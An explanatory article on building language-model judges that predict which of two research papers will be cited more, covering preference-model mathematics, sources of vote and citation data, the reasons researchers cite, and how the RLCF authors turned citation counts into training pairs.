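# Training AI judges of research impact on citation counts

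## What a citation-trained preference model is

A citation-trained preference model is a language model trained on the citation records of past papers to predict which of two pieces of research other researchers will cite more. Its builders assemble several hundred thousand pairs of papers, each pair similar in age and subject, and mark the more cited paper in each pair as the winner. They hope the model can also judge work too new to have citations, or ideas that nobody has carried out yet.

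In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model they call Scientific Judge to compare two physics papers, posted on 5 and 10 November 2010. "One-side forward-backward asymmetry at the LHC", by Wang, Xiao and Zhu, proposes a new way to measure a lopsidedness in how top quarks emerge from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. "Identifying Boosted Objects with N-subjettiness", by Thaler and Van Tilburg, introduces a measure of the shape of particle jets that helps physicists pick out fast-moving top quarks from the background. The model receives both titles, abstracts and dates, a note that today is 10 December 2025, and an instruction to "determine which paper has a higher citation count". It writes out some reasoning and finishes with a single letter, A or B. Scientific Judge correctly chose the N-subjettiness paper. Its written reasoning was that the jet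 measure had become a standard tool, while the asymmetry was a niche idea.

That reasoning draws on things that happened after 2010, so the model may be relying partly on memorized information. This is less likely for a pair of papers from July 2025, one on an algorithm for training language models (Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO) and the other on a method for generating synthetic training instructions (Self-Foveate). Scientific Judge correctly picked GSPO. Both comparisons are about citation counts, not whether a paper is correct or important in some way that citations miss.

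### Pairs, scores and rewards

A *preference pair* is two papers with a label marking which one is preferred. A *preference model*, or judge, is trained on such pairs to predict which of two items a group of people would favour. Here the group is the researchers who write later papers. When developers use the judge's verdicts as the training signal for another model, the judge becomes a *reward model*. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because the same judge can sort a reading list quite well and still provide a poor training signal for another model.

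The usual way to build a preference model comes from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. Every item has a score *s*, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Suppose paper A has a score of 2 and paper B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that A wins is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes each item as having a hidden strength, and any single choice between two items as a noisy reading of those strengths.

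A neural network reads each text and outputs a score, and training adjusts the network until the scores fit the labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses the penalty log(1 + exp(s_loser − s_winner)) for each pair. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the label says A won and 1.31 if it says B won. Labels to which the model assigned a low probability get larger penalties and change the scores more. Training can still work when some labels favor the wrong text, because the model predicts only the probability that each text wins.

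Unlike a model that scores each paper, Scientific Judge writes out its reasoning and a letter for the paper it prefers. During training it earns 1 if the letter matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Scores always put papers in a single ranking, but a model that outputs letters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its answer when the two papers swap places. Tong and colleagues therefore test every pair in both orders and give credit only when both answers are right. The Bradley–Terry model still describes well what such a judge is supposed to estimate.

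### Learning from votes

Companies mostly train reward models for chatbots by asking people to compare two answers, which is slow and expensive. Askell and colleagues say a typical hand-labelled dataset has thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, whereas they could assemble datasets of millions from public websites. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 training pairs from papers on arXiv, the preprint server, without asking anyone to judge them, because researchers already cite each other and databases record the counts.

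Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call such judgments "found" as opposed to "elicited". They collected 317 million of them, on 2.8 million texts. They class citations as community votes, like upvotes on jokes and on answers to programming questions. They distinguish these votes from gatekeepers' verdicts, such as a conference accepting a paper, and experts' selections, such as a jury awarding a prize. A community vote pools many people's choices, so one annotator's odd taste can't decide it. But authors also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with merit.

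Another argument for learning from votes is that written criteria seem to leave something out. Spangher and colleagues compared models trained directly on texts and preferences with models that could use only computer programs and written rubrics. For code, mathematics, journalism and law, the rubrics and programs recovered at least 85% of the preference that the full models could predict. For a group of fields that includes peer review, they recovered 61% to 85%, and community votes were the hardest kind of preference to put into words. The researchers don't go as far as calling the remainder tacit knowledge, but a checklist for promising papers would probably miss part of what makes researchers take up a paper.

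AI developers first tried the method on a large scale with votes from question-and-answer sites. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained preference models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism, then fine-tuned them on small hand-labelled sets. When fine-tuned on only 500 labelled pairs, models above roughly a billion parameters did significantly better if they had first been trained on the public data. The public data helped more, by about five percentage points at that size, when the team converted each ranking into separate "good" and "bad" labels. They guessed that a model that has learned one site's ranking has to unlearn part of it elsewhere. If so, some of what a model learns from votes applies only to the group that voted, and the same may well be true of citations.

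The source of the votes also matters. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and ran it on RewardBench, a common test for reward models. It scored 84.4 with Stack Exchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. Data from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, although most of the test is not about mathematics. When they trained on up to 15 million pairs, the judges got better at catching planted errors with larger models and more data, but showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference.

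Raw vote counts favor older comments, which have had more time to attract readers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which holds 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, corrects for this by including a pair only if the higher-voted comment was posted later. Suppose someone posts a reply at nine in the morning and someone else posts another at noon. If the morning reply leads by 40 votes to 25, its lead may come from the three extra hours, so the pair is left out. If the noon reply leads by 40 to 25, longer exposure can't explain its lead, so the pair is included with the noon reply as the winner. This rule discards a lot of data but makes the labels more reliable.

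Papers have the same problem, on a scale of years. The N-subjettiness pair would pass the Stanford rule because the winner came out five days after the loser. The GSPO pair would fail because the winner came out a week earlier, a head start that Scientific Judge listed among its reasons. Instead of using this rule, Tong and colleagues pair papers published at around the same time. A gap of about a week hardly matters for the N-subjettiness pair after fifteen years, but matters somewhat more for the GSPO pair after five months.

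The timing rule leaves other faults in place. Reddit shows scores publicly, and as the dataset's makers note, a high score attracts further votes. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored irrelevant answers taken from related questions above machine-written answers backed by relevant evidence. This is likely because vote data pairs answers that people posted to the same question, so very few of the lower-voted answers in training were off-topic. Citation data has a similar gap, because both papers in a pair are finished work that somebody thought worth posting, so the training data gives a judge few examples of nonsense to reject.

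### The three stages of RLCF

Tong and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). First, they build SciJudgeBench, a dataset of paper pairs matched by field and time, in which the paper with clearly more citations is marked as preferred. Second, they train Scientific Judge on those pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Third, they use the judge as a reward model for Scientific Thinker, a language model that reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and proposes a follow-up study. Scientific Thinker writes several proposals for the same paper, the judge compares every proposal with every other, and each proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

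### From author records to abstracts

People were predicting citations long before language models could read an abstract. The 2003 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used a large archive of physics papers. Its first task was to predict how many citations each paper would receive over the next three months (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2003, *KDD Cup 2003 Winners*). Manjunatha, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003) won with a time-series method, described in *Citation prediction using time series approach KDD Cup 2003 (task 1)*. This method suits papers that already have a citation history but doesn't help with new papers.

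For new papers, researchers turned to facts about who wrote them and where they appeared. *Early Indicators of Scientific Impact* (2020) reports that Fu and Aliferis used author, venue and citation features in 2008 to predict citation counts ten years ahead, and that a few years later Yan and colleagues found the author's expertise and the venue's impact to be crucial. *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2020) lists dozens of such features, including the authors' past citations, the rank of their institutions, the journal's impact factor and the number of references. One model in that survey used no early citations and sorted papers into two citation classes with 87% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 66% with three classes.

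Those numbers are respectable, but a system of this kind is a poor judge of research. Hou and colleagues point out that a paper's length and the length of its reference list improve the predictions, though neither is a measure of quality. They also note that many papers with nearly identical features have completely different citation histories. A predictor that relies on the author's name can't rank two ideas from the same person or judge an idea that a machine has just produced. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) still takes this approach, describing a predictor that combines the text with separate reputation measures for the first author, the last author and the authors in between.

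Text-only prediction became practical once language models could turn an abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning. Li and Jacobson (2026) report in *MIRAI* that Vital Jr. and colleagues used embeddings of titles and abstracts alone to predict whether a paper would land above or below a citation cutoff, with 80% accuracy. Li and Jacobson's own model adds the publication date and predicts citations over five years. For papers from 2021, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They chose a small network on top of embeddings because, on their reading of earlier results, asking a large language model directly costs far more and gains little. Tong and colleagues instead used a large language model directly. Leaving out the author list does not stop reputation from influencing either kind of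 model, since an abstract that announces a new Gemini model reveals which company wrote it.

### Who wants such a judge

The most obvious use of such a model is filtering papers. arXiv received a record 30,045 submissions in March 2026, too many for anyone to read even the abstracts. Li and Jacobson say that researchers, funding bodies and institutions need help with literature filtering, recommendation and resource allocation. The US National Science Foundation issued 25% fewer new grants in 2025 than its ten-year average, so each choice among proposals matters more. In 2013, *Research prioritization through prediction of future impact on biomedical science* had already proposed predicting a finding's citations from its biomedical content, rather than its authors' reputation, and using the prediction as a proxy for its impact.

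Tong and colleagues are more interested in AI systems that do research themselves. They argue that most training for such systems has gone into searching the literature and running experiments, and neither skill helps a system judge which questions are worth the effort. Experienced scientists can judge this, but there are few of them and each knows only a few areas. A judge that covers all of arXiv could rank a system's ideas before anyone uses computing time on them, or train the system to have better ones. Training places far greater demands on the judge, because it scores the model's output many thousands of times and the model will learn whatever it wrongly rewards, whereas a reader who trusts a bad ranking misses a good paper.

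Such a judge could also predict outcomes other than citations. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small language models learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. An idea that does better in experiments can still attract few citations, so a system choosing its next project might reasonably use both predictions.

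## What citation counts record about a paper

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it would collect on average, added up over all future years. Write c_t(p) for the citations that paper *p* receives in year *t* after publication, and E[…] for an average over chance. Then:

I(p) = E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + E[c_3(p)] + …

The definition uses an average because citation counts depend partly on luck. A paper might pick up 30 or 50 citations in its third year, depending on who happens to come across it, and the recorded count is only one of the possible outcomes. Because this definition equates impact with citations, a judge that predicts citations well also predicts impact well. Tong and colleagues support the definition with David Hume's argument that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations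 as the research community's verdict.

People use "impact" to mean at least four things: how much attention a paper gets, how much later researchers use it, how good the science is, and how much it eventually changes the field. The same paper often rates high on one and low on another. A surprising psychology experiment can attract a lot of attention and turn out to be wrong, and a careful measurement can be correct but useful to only three laboratories. A citation count most directly records use, since every citation comes from a later paper, but many of these uses are so slight that the later paper would have been much the same without them. The count is a weaker guide to how much a paper eventually changes its field, and a very poor guide to whether its findings are sound.

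Citation counts are also a patchy record of attention, because most readers never cite what they read. In a preprint excerpted by infoDOCKET (2017), a library news site, one researcher counted 4,000 to 8,000 downloads a year of their own papers, after removing bots and repeat readers. The papers had about ten downloads for every citation, and the most downloaded were not always the most cited. This is only one researcher's record, but it suggests that two papers with equal citation counts can have very different audiences.

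### Why researchers cite

Two main theories explain why researchers cite papers. In the normative theory, which goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, a citation acknowledges an intellectual debt. If that is right, a paper's citation count is a fair measure of its influence on later researchers. In the social constructivist theory, references are there to help a paper persuade its readers. An author may cite a famous name to make a claim look respectable, a rival's work to show what is new in their own, or a standard handful of papers because everyone in the field does.

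Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, assume that both theories are partly right. At any moment, some researchers are looking for ideas, and others have already written a sentence and need a citation to support it. If well-known papers mostly attract people who need a respectable reference, a paper with 1,000 citations might be only slightly more influential than one with 100. If they mostly attract people looking for ideas, the difference in influence could be larger than the counts suggest.

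Case studies had pointed towards the first possibility. Susan Leigh Star, who wrote a classic paper on "boundary objects", argued that papers citing it tend to miss key features of the concept. Mizruchi and Fein found that citations of DiMaggio and Powell's famous paper on why organisations come to resemble each other are only loosely connected to its content. But these studies looked at only a few celebrated papers. Outsiders who judge a citation from the surrounding text also miss any influence the author didn't state, so they may count too many citations as empty.

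### How many citations mark real influence

In 2018, Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed 63,049 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two references in their own paper. They received answers from 9,380 people about 17,154 references, mostly to work in 15 fields. Respondents rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project).

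After the team removed self-citations, 54% of references had minor or very minor influence. Just 17.6% had a major influence, meaning they shaped a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory or method. The pattern was similar across most fields, although physical chemists and applied physicists most often chose the middle rating. So most cited works had little influence on the papers that cited them, as the persuasion theory would predict.

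Citations to famous papers are more likely to reflect a major influence, so empty citations are a less serious problem for citation-based labels than they would be if they were concentrated on those papers. The chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% if it had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. In the fitted model, every tenfold increase in citations multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which implies roughly 8.5% at ten citations. At these rates, a paper with 1,000 citations had a major influence on about 156 later papers and a paper with 10 citations on about one, so the gap in influence is wider than the gap in citations. This calculation is rough because the survey covered recent citations, and earlier ones may have been different.

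In many fields, the rate of influential citations changed little between zero and 100 citations, a range that probably includes the vast majority of papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that raw counts are a reasonable proxy for the overall influence of most papers but understate the influence of the most famous ones. A preference model only has to predict which of two papers ranks higher, and on average, raw counts and influential citations should rank the same paper higher.

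*Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, gives more detail on where the weak citations come from. Authors had found 58% of their references before the project began or in its early stages. They found the rest later, increasingly through database searches, after they had made the main decisions. They knew these later references less well and thought less of them, and they gave the lowest quality ratings to references they found during peer review. Many citations therefore depend on whether a paper is easy to find and convenient to mention, so a judge trained on citation counts may learn to recognise convenience as well as importance.

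The survey has some weaknesses. Only about 15% of the people contacted finished it, the team favoured fields with highly cited journals, and respondents may misremember what influenced them. They might also exaggerate how much famous papers influenced them. The team could check for this because it had shown some respondents the reference's citation count. Seeing the count made no measurable difference to the influence they reported.

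*Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) uses language models to sort references by their impact on the citing paper. A model reads the sentences that mention each reference and labels it high, medium or low impact compared with the others in the list. A high label means the citing paper would not have been possible without that reference. The model repeats the task three times with the references shuffled, because their order affects its answers, and *Crystal* uses the most common label.

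Collison and colleagues tested Crystal on 1,783 citations that people had already labelled as important or unimportant. With GPT-5.1, it agreed with the human labels 78.6% of the time. Calling every citation unimportant would have scored 67.1%, so the model can distinguish the two somewhat, but it missed more than a third of the citations that people considered important. In a small pilot, six doctoral students ranked the references in papers they had co-written, and GPT-5.1's rankings had a correlation above 0.7 with theirs.

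The team then ran Crystal on more than 46,000 papers citing work from the 1996 and 2000 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It labelled 17% to 19% of the citations as high impact and about half as low impact, almost exactly the shares in the author survey. This agreement was partly built in, because the team had instructed the model that a paper typically has one to five high-impact references and that most references are low impact.

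Collison and colleagues also checked three papers that had won the ACL's test-of-time award, which honours work from 10 or 25 years earlier. A 1996 paper by Berger and colleagues ranked first of 577 in its group, with 712 high-impact citations. Carletta's paper from the same year ranked fourth with 190, while a paper by Ratnaparkhi had 229 and no award. Gildea and Jurafsky's paper ranked fourth of 1,184 in the 2000 group. All three winners rank near the top, but three papers are a small sample, and they might well rank near the top on raw counts too. A paper on speech production by Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer is more informative. It has more citations than the Berger paper but fewer high-impact ones, so if the two formed a preference pair, the winner would depend on which citations one counted.

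### How citations attract more citations

Researchers can't read everything that might be relevant, and it is hard to tell at a glance which papers are good. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how they often use a paper's status, including its citation count, as a shortcut. They read highly cited papers first and cite some of them, which raises those papers' counts further. Merton called this cumulative advantage the Matthew effect in 1968, after a Gospel verse about the rich getting richer.

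A simple model known as Pólya's urn shows how far the citation counts of two equally good papers could diverge by chance. Each paper starts with one citation, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. If paper A gets it, A leads by two to one and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next. After many rounds, A's share of the total is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so half the time one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other.

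Real researchers do look at what papers contain, so the effect should be weaker than that. Measuring it requires a case where a paper's status changes but its content doesn't. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found one in the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's appointments of prominent life scientists. An appointment can't improve a paper the scientist has already published, so a later jump in citations must come from something else. The researchers did find an effect of status, MIT News reports in *How the 'Matthew Effect' helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. Citations rose to 12% above the expected level, with a much larger effect on papers published shortly before the award, according to The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*.

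A 12% increase would take a paper from 100 citations to 112, putting it ahead of a paper with 105 but not one with 200. Tong and colleagues keep only pairs with a clear gap in citations, so a boost of this size would rarely change a label. It could matter more if it came early and then compounded, as in the urn.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested compounding in a 2006 experiment on music. Thousands of people listened to unknown songs and downloaded the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts, while others were in one of several "worlds" and saw only the counts from their own world. Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. If papers behave similarly, labels should be most reliable when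 the two papers differ a great deal in appeal, and closer to chance when they don't.

Teplitskiy and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate, as a percentile, the quality of a paper they had cited. They first showed a random 15% of respondents the paper's citation count and its rank within its field. For papers in the bottom half of their field, seeing this information lowered the rating by 2.9 points for overall quality, 3.7 for novelty and 4.9 for generalizability. Ratings of papers in the top half rose little or not at all. These effects are small, but the respondents had already cited the papers, and many would have had some idea of their standing. Someone reading a paper for the first time might react more strongly.

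Cumulative advantage also creates influence. Researchers in the survey had discovered highly cited papers earlier in their projects, heard about them more often from colleagues and read them more closely, which gives those papers more chance to change what the researchers do. A paper that gains an early lead by luck can therefore go on to make a real contribution to the field. Its citation count will then track its eventual influence fairly well, even if an equally good paper has been overlooked.

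### Citations and whether findings hold up

In the status experiment, the citation count had no statistically significant effect on ratings of a paper's validity. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that researchers may feel able to judge validity for themselves, or may not think that citation counts reveal much about it. Evidence from replication, in which a new team repeats an experiment to see whether the result holds, suggests that such doubts about citation counts would be justified.

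*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations to 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not close after the failures became public. Of the later citations to failed papers that the study examined, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

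Before the replications, researchers in the field bet on which results would hold up, and their predictions were fairly accurate. The papers they doubted also tended to have more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, and that interesting results then attract citations. They say they cannot test this explanation with their data.

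One objection is that the study divides papers too sharply. In a 2024 blog post, also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes Carol Ting, who points out that the study seems to treat every psychology finding with a non-significant replication as a false positive. The team behind the psychology project had warned against that reading. A replication can miss a real effect, or find a smaller one that falls just short of significance.

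A larger collection of replications does not show the same gap. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) analysed 190 replication attempts from eight sources, and 80 of the attempts succeeded. Papers with more citations were, if anything, slightly more likely to replicate, but the data favoured no relationship by about 13 to 1. It is probably safer to conclude that citation counts are almost useless for predicting whether a result will replicate than that high counts are a warning sign.

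Dougherty and Horne also compared citations with two other signs of careful work in about 45,000 psychology and neuroscience articles. About one in eight contained a reporting error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Articles with such an error averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for those without, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as the number of tests and the journal. The strength of the statistical evidence was almost the same in papers with ten citations as in papers with more than 1,000. These comparisons don't measure a paper's importance or originality, which citations may reflect better. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* treats citations as a good proxy for scientific interest while agreeing that they do not predict replicability.

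Citation counts fall when a paper's findings are called into question, but slowly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication, using each paper's earlier record to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They estimated a 14% fall, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the fall grew over time. Other things may have changed in the same years, including psychologists' standards of evidence. Retraction has a stronger effect. According to *Self-correction in science*, it cuts a paper's citations to less than half in the following years, but retracted papers still receive about two a year on average.

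Even a 14% fall rarely changes which of two papers has more citations, and the citations from before the failure stay in the total. A judge trained on such totals gets very little reward for noticing that a study is weak. It might even learn to favour surprising claims, since they attract interest. But most of this evidence comes from psychology and economics, while SciJudgeBench draws largely on computer science, mathematics and physics. The problem could be smaller in those fields, for example in mathematics, where readers can check a proof themselves.

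### Missing citations and empty ones

Some influence leaves no citations. Once an idea reaches the textbooks, people use it without naming its source. Researchers routinely run t-tests, for example, but almost never cite William Gosset's 1908 paper. Scientists may use a piece of software every day and mention it only by name, or not at all. Engineers who build a product from a published method usually write no paper in which to cite it. The survey of citing authors doesn't measure any of this influence, because it started from existing references and asked only about influence on research.

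These gaps affect some papers more than others. A theoretical paper that other theorists extend will get citations for most of its uses, but a paper about a practical tool may get few. If a preference pair contains one of each, the label may favour the less useful paper. A judge trained on many such pairs could learn to undervalue practical work, especially in fields with close ties to industry.

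A paper can also gain citations without having any influence. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, 7.3% of the references were self-citations. Many of these are reasonable, since researchers build on their own earlier work, but they aren't evidence of what anyone else thought of it. Some editors and reviewers press authors to add references as a condition of publication, and some companies sell citations. Fifty purchased citations would make little difference to a paper with thousands, but they would put a paper with 10 genuine ones ahead of a paper with 30, so pairs of obscure papers are the easiest to corrupt.

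If a chatbot makes up a paper, no real paper gains a citation unless a database mistakenly matches the invented title to a real one. Citations to real papers that an author adds on a chatbot's suggestion, without reading them, are probably a bigger concern for training data because they look like any other citation. If chatbots tend to suggest papers that are already well known, they will also strengthen cumulative advantage, and counts from the mid-2020s onwards will reflect researchers' own choices less than earlier counts did.

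### What survives the noise

Many citations together can be good evidence of a paper's influence, even though each one is weak evidence. Suppose each citation has a 10% chance of marking a major influence, independently of the others. If one paper has 20 citations and another has 40, the less cited paper will have more major influences about 14% of the time, and the two will tie about 12% of the time. With 200 and 400 citations, the less cited paper will have more in well under 1% of cases. Labels based on citation counts are therefore much more reliable when the counts are large and far apart.

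Averaging removes only errors that are as likely to favour one kind of paper as another. If researchers consistently cite surprising results more than solid ones, or theory more than software, training on more pairs will strengthen that preference in the judge. Extra citations that come from status, such as those following a prize, are mostly random noise to a judge that sees no author names, except where the abstract reveals which group wrote the paper.

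The best argument for citations is that no other measure covers so many papers. Collison and colleagues note that OpenAlex, a public database, holds 248 million papers and 1.9 billion citation links. Expert assessment on that scale is not feasible, since Britain's 2014 review of university research cost almost £250 million and covered only a selection of the country's output. Experts also disagree a good deal, so their judgments would be noisy too.

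A model may be able to filter out some of the empty citations without reducing coverage. Collison and colleagues estimate that one machine running an openly available model could process all 46,890 papers in their dataset in about ten days. At that speed, a hundred such machines could process the reference lists of 2.1 million papers, the number Tong and colleagues used to build SciJudgeBench, in under five days. Access to the text would be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since licensing restrictions removed the reference details from about 85% of the records that the team requested from its main data source. The resulting labels would also contain Crystal's mistakes, and filtering individual citations would not correct for the effects of status or capture influence that never produced a citation.

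## Turning citation counts into preference pairs

Tong and colleagues used raw citation totals without trying to separate influential citations from empty ones, so the reliability of their labels depends on where the totals came from and which papers they paired. They began with arXiv's full metadata archive of 2.9 million papers and found citation counts for 2.3 million of them. For training, they kept the 2.1 million papers published by the end of 2024, each with a title, abstract, date, subject category and citation count.

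About 600,000 papers dropped out because they had no citation count. If most of them are obscure, the remaining papers are somewhat more successful than arXiv as a whole, and the judge trains on fewer failures than it should.

### Where the counts come from

Citation counts come from databases that match the reference lists of later papers to the works they cite. For a test on papers from 2025, Tong and colleagues used NASA's Astrophysics Data System. They don't name the source for the training pairs, which makes those labels harder to check, because counts for the same paper can differ a lot between databases.

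In *OpenAlex*, Borrego and Urbano (2025) describe a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications that three databases all index. OpenAlex, which is free, held 586 million references from these publications, while the two main commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, held 725 million and 727 million. OpenAlex held fewer partly because it discards references to works outside its index, whereas the other two record them. It also loses some references to works that it does index. For one article that Borrego and Urbano checked, the OpenAlex record included only five of the nine references, and the missing ones included a book that OpenAlex lists elsewhere.

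If every paper lost a fifth of its citations, the more cited paper in each pair would still be ahead. A dataset that requires a minimum gap would lose some pairs, though, because a lead of 10 to 2 would become roughly 8 to 2. Uneven losses are worse because they can reverse a label. A paper cited in journals with well-kept records might appear to have more citations than an equally popular one cited mostly in reports and small journals.

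Databases can also contain citations that nobody made. Many take their reference lists from Crossref, which stores what publishers submit without checking it. Borrego and Urbano cite an analysis of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the registered references did not appear in the articles. According to *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024), the stored number of references in OpenAlex and Scopus also sometimes differs from the number actually listed, because of data errors. It is therefore safer to count the links between papers than to copy the stored total.

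None of this rules out OpenAlex, which other researchers have found suitable for citation analysis in most fields. But the counts for both papers in a pair should come from the same database on the same day. A cautious builder could also label every pair separately with two databases and drop the pairs where the labels differ.

### Merging versions of the same paper

Many papers exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and researchers may cite any of them. A database that treats the versions as separate works splits the citations between them. If 50 papers cite the preprint and 40 others cite the journal article, either record would lose to a paper with 60 citations, although 90 papers have cited the work. Borrego and Urbano list the handling of versions among OpenAlex's weaknesses.

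The easiest way to merge versions of a paper is to match them by a shared identifier, usually a DOI, the permanent code publishers register for each article. This fails when the preprint and the published article have different DOIs. *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025) suggests comparing titles and authors in such cases. *PreprintResolver* (2023) describes a tool that takes a paper's arXiv number and searches four literature databases for the published version. Title matching misses some versions because authors often rename a paper before publication, and it can wrongly merge unrelated papers, which sometimes share a title.

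Google Scholar merges many versions of the same work but misses some. *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) examined its records for Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The main record combined 830 versions, but another 164 records for the same work remained separate, with up to 3,714 citations between them. Missing those citations would make little difference to a work as famous as Shannon's, but missing even a few can change which of two ordinary papers is preferred.

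After finding a paper's versions, the builder has to combine the lists of citing papers rather than add up the totals. Suppose 40 papers cite the preprint and 30 cite the journal article, including 10 that cite both. The merged paper has 60 citations, not 70. The builder also has to merge versions of the citing papers, or a citing paper with two versions will count twice.

arXiv keeps all revisions of a preprint under one number, so SciJudgeBench should rarely contain the same paper twice. The risk is in the counts. Tong and colleagues describe no merging step, which does no harm if their source had already merged the versions. If it hadn't, papers that later appeared in journals would lose the citations to the journal version, and the labels would be biased against them.

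### Surveys and other documents that aren't original research

A survey, or review article, summarises other people's work. Researchers often cite one in place of a whole literature, so it can collect many citations without containing a new idea. This is a problem if the judge is meant to assess original ideas rather than only predict citations, because it could learn to favour any abstract that describes a comprehensive overview. An idea-generating model trained with that judge would then be rewarded for proposing surveys.

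Tong and colleagues don't describe a filter for surveys. Their reference list includes an overview of the image-recognition system YOLOv11 and an erratum to a physics paper, apparently because both appear in example pairs. An erratum corrects an earlier article and will almost always get fewer citations than a research paper, so the judge learns very little about research from a pair that contains one.

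Removing such documents is hard because the database's own labels are unreliable, at least in OpenAlex, as Borrego and Urbano show. Of 1,751 documents with "new editor in chief" in the title, OpenAlex classed 1,301 as articles and only 350 as editorials. Borrego and Urbano also cite a study of 6.6 million records, which found more than 300,000 that OpenAlex labelled as articles or reviews but Web of Science labelled as something else. OpenAlex was almost always wrong in the cases the researchers checked by hand. The 300,000 figure excludes reviews labelled as articles and articles labelled as reviews, which are the errors that matter most here.

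Dropping every arXiv paper with "survey" in its title would remove reviews of machine learning, but also astronomers' surveys of the sky, which are original research and often very important. A language model that reads the abstract should be able to tell the two apart, and the builder could check a few hundred of its decisions by hand. Alternatively, the builder could keep the reviews but pair them only with other reviews, so that being a review never helps a paper win.

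### Matching papers and setting a minimum gap

Tong and colleagues then paired papers that were in the same arXiv subcategory and had similar publication dates, which gave 720,341 training pairs. Physics accounts for 598,426 of them, or 83%. Computer science has 75,530 and mathematics 32,182. The other 14,203 come from economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology, quantitative finance and statistics.

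So the judge sees about eight physics pairs for every pair in computer science, and much of what it learns will be about what physicists cite. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this imbalance in *SCIIMPACT* by setting target quotas of 10,000 pairs in each of four large fields and 1,000 in each of 15 others. They also required at least ten citations per paper and a citation ratio of two within each pair.

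Matched papers often have similar counts, and a lead of 12 citations to 11 means almost nothing. Tong and colleagues therefore keep a training pair only if it passes two tests. Write c_hi for the higher count and c_lo for the lower:

c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8

(c_hi − c_lo) / c_hi ≥ 0.3

For the main test set they raise the thresholds to 32 citations and 50%. Some examples:

| Citations | Gap | Gap as share of higher count | Training rule | Main test rule |
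|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 v 2 | 8 | 80% | keep | drop |
| 26 v 18 | 8 | 31% | keep | drop |
| 27 v 19 | 8 | 29.6% | drop | drop |
| 60 v 40 | 20 | 33% | keep | drop |
| 100 v 75 | 25 | 25% | drop | drop |
| 100 v 50 | 50 | 50% | keep | keep |

The two training thresholds, 8 citations and 30% of the higher count, are equal when the higher count is about 26.7. Only the 8-citation threshold matters below that count, and only the 30% threshold matters above it. The rule therefore keeps 26 v 18 but drops 27 v 19. For the main test, the thresholds are equal at 64 citations.

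The absolute rule excludes pairs such as 3 v 1 citations, which would pass the relative rule because the gap is 67%, though two stray citations could produce it. A pair such as 1,000 v 992 would pass the absolute rule, but the relative rule excludes it because the gap is only 0.8%.

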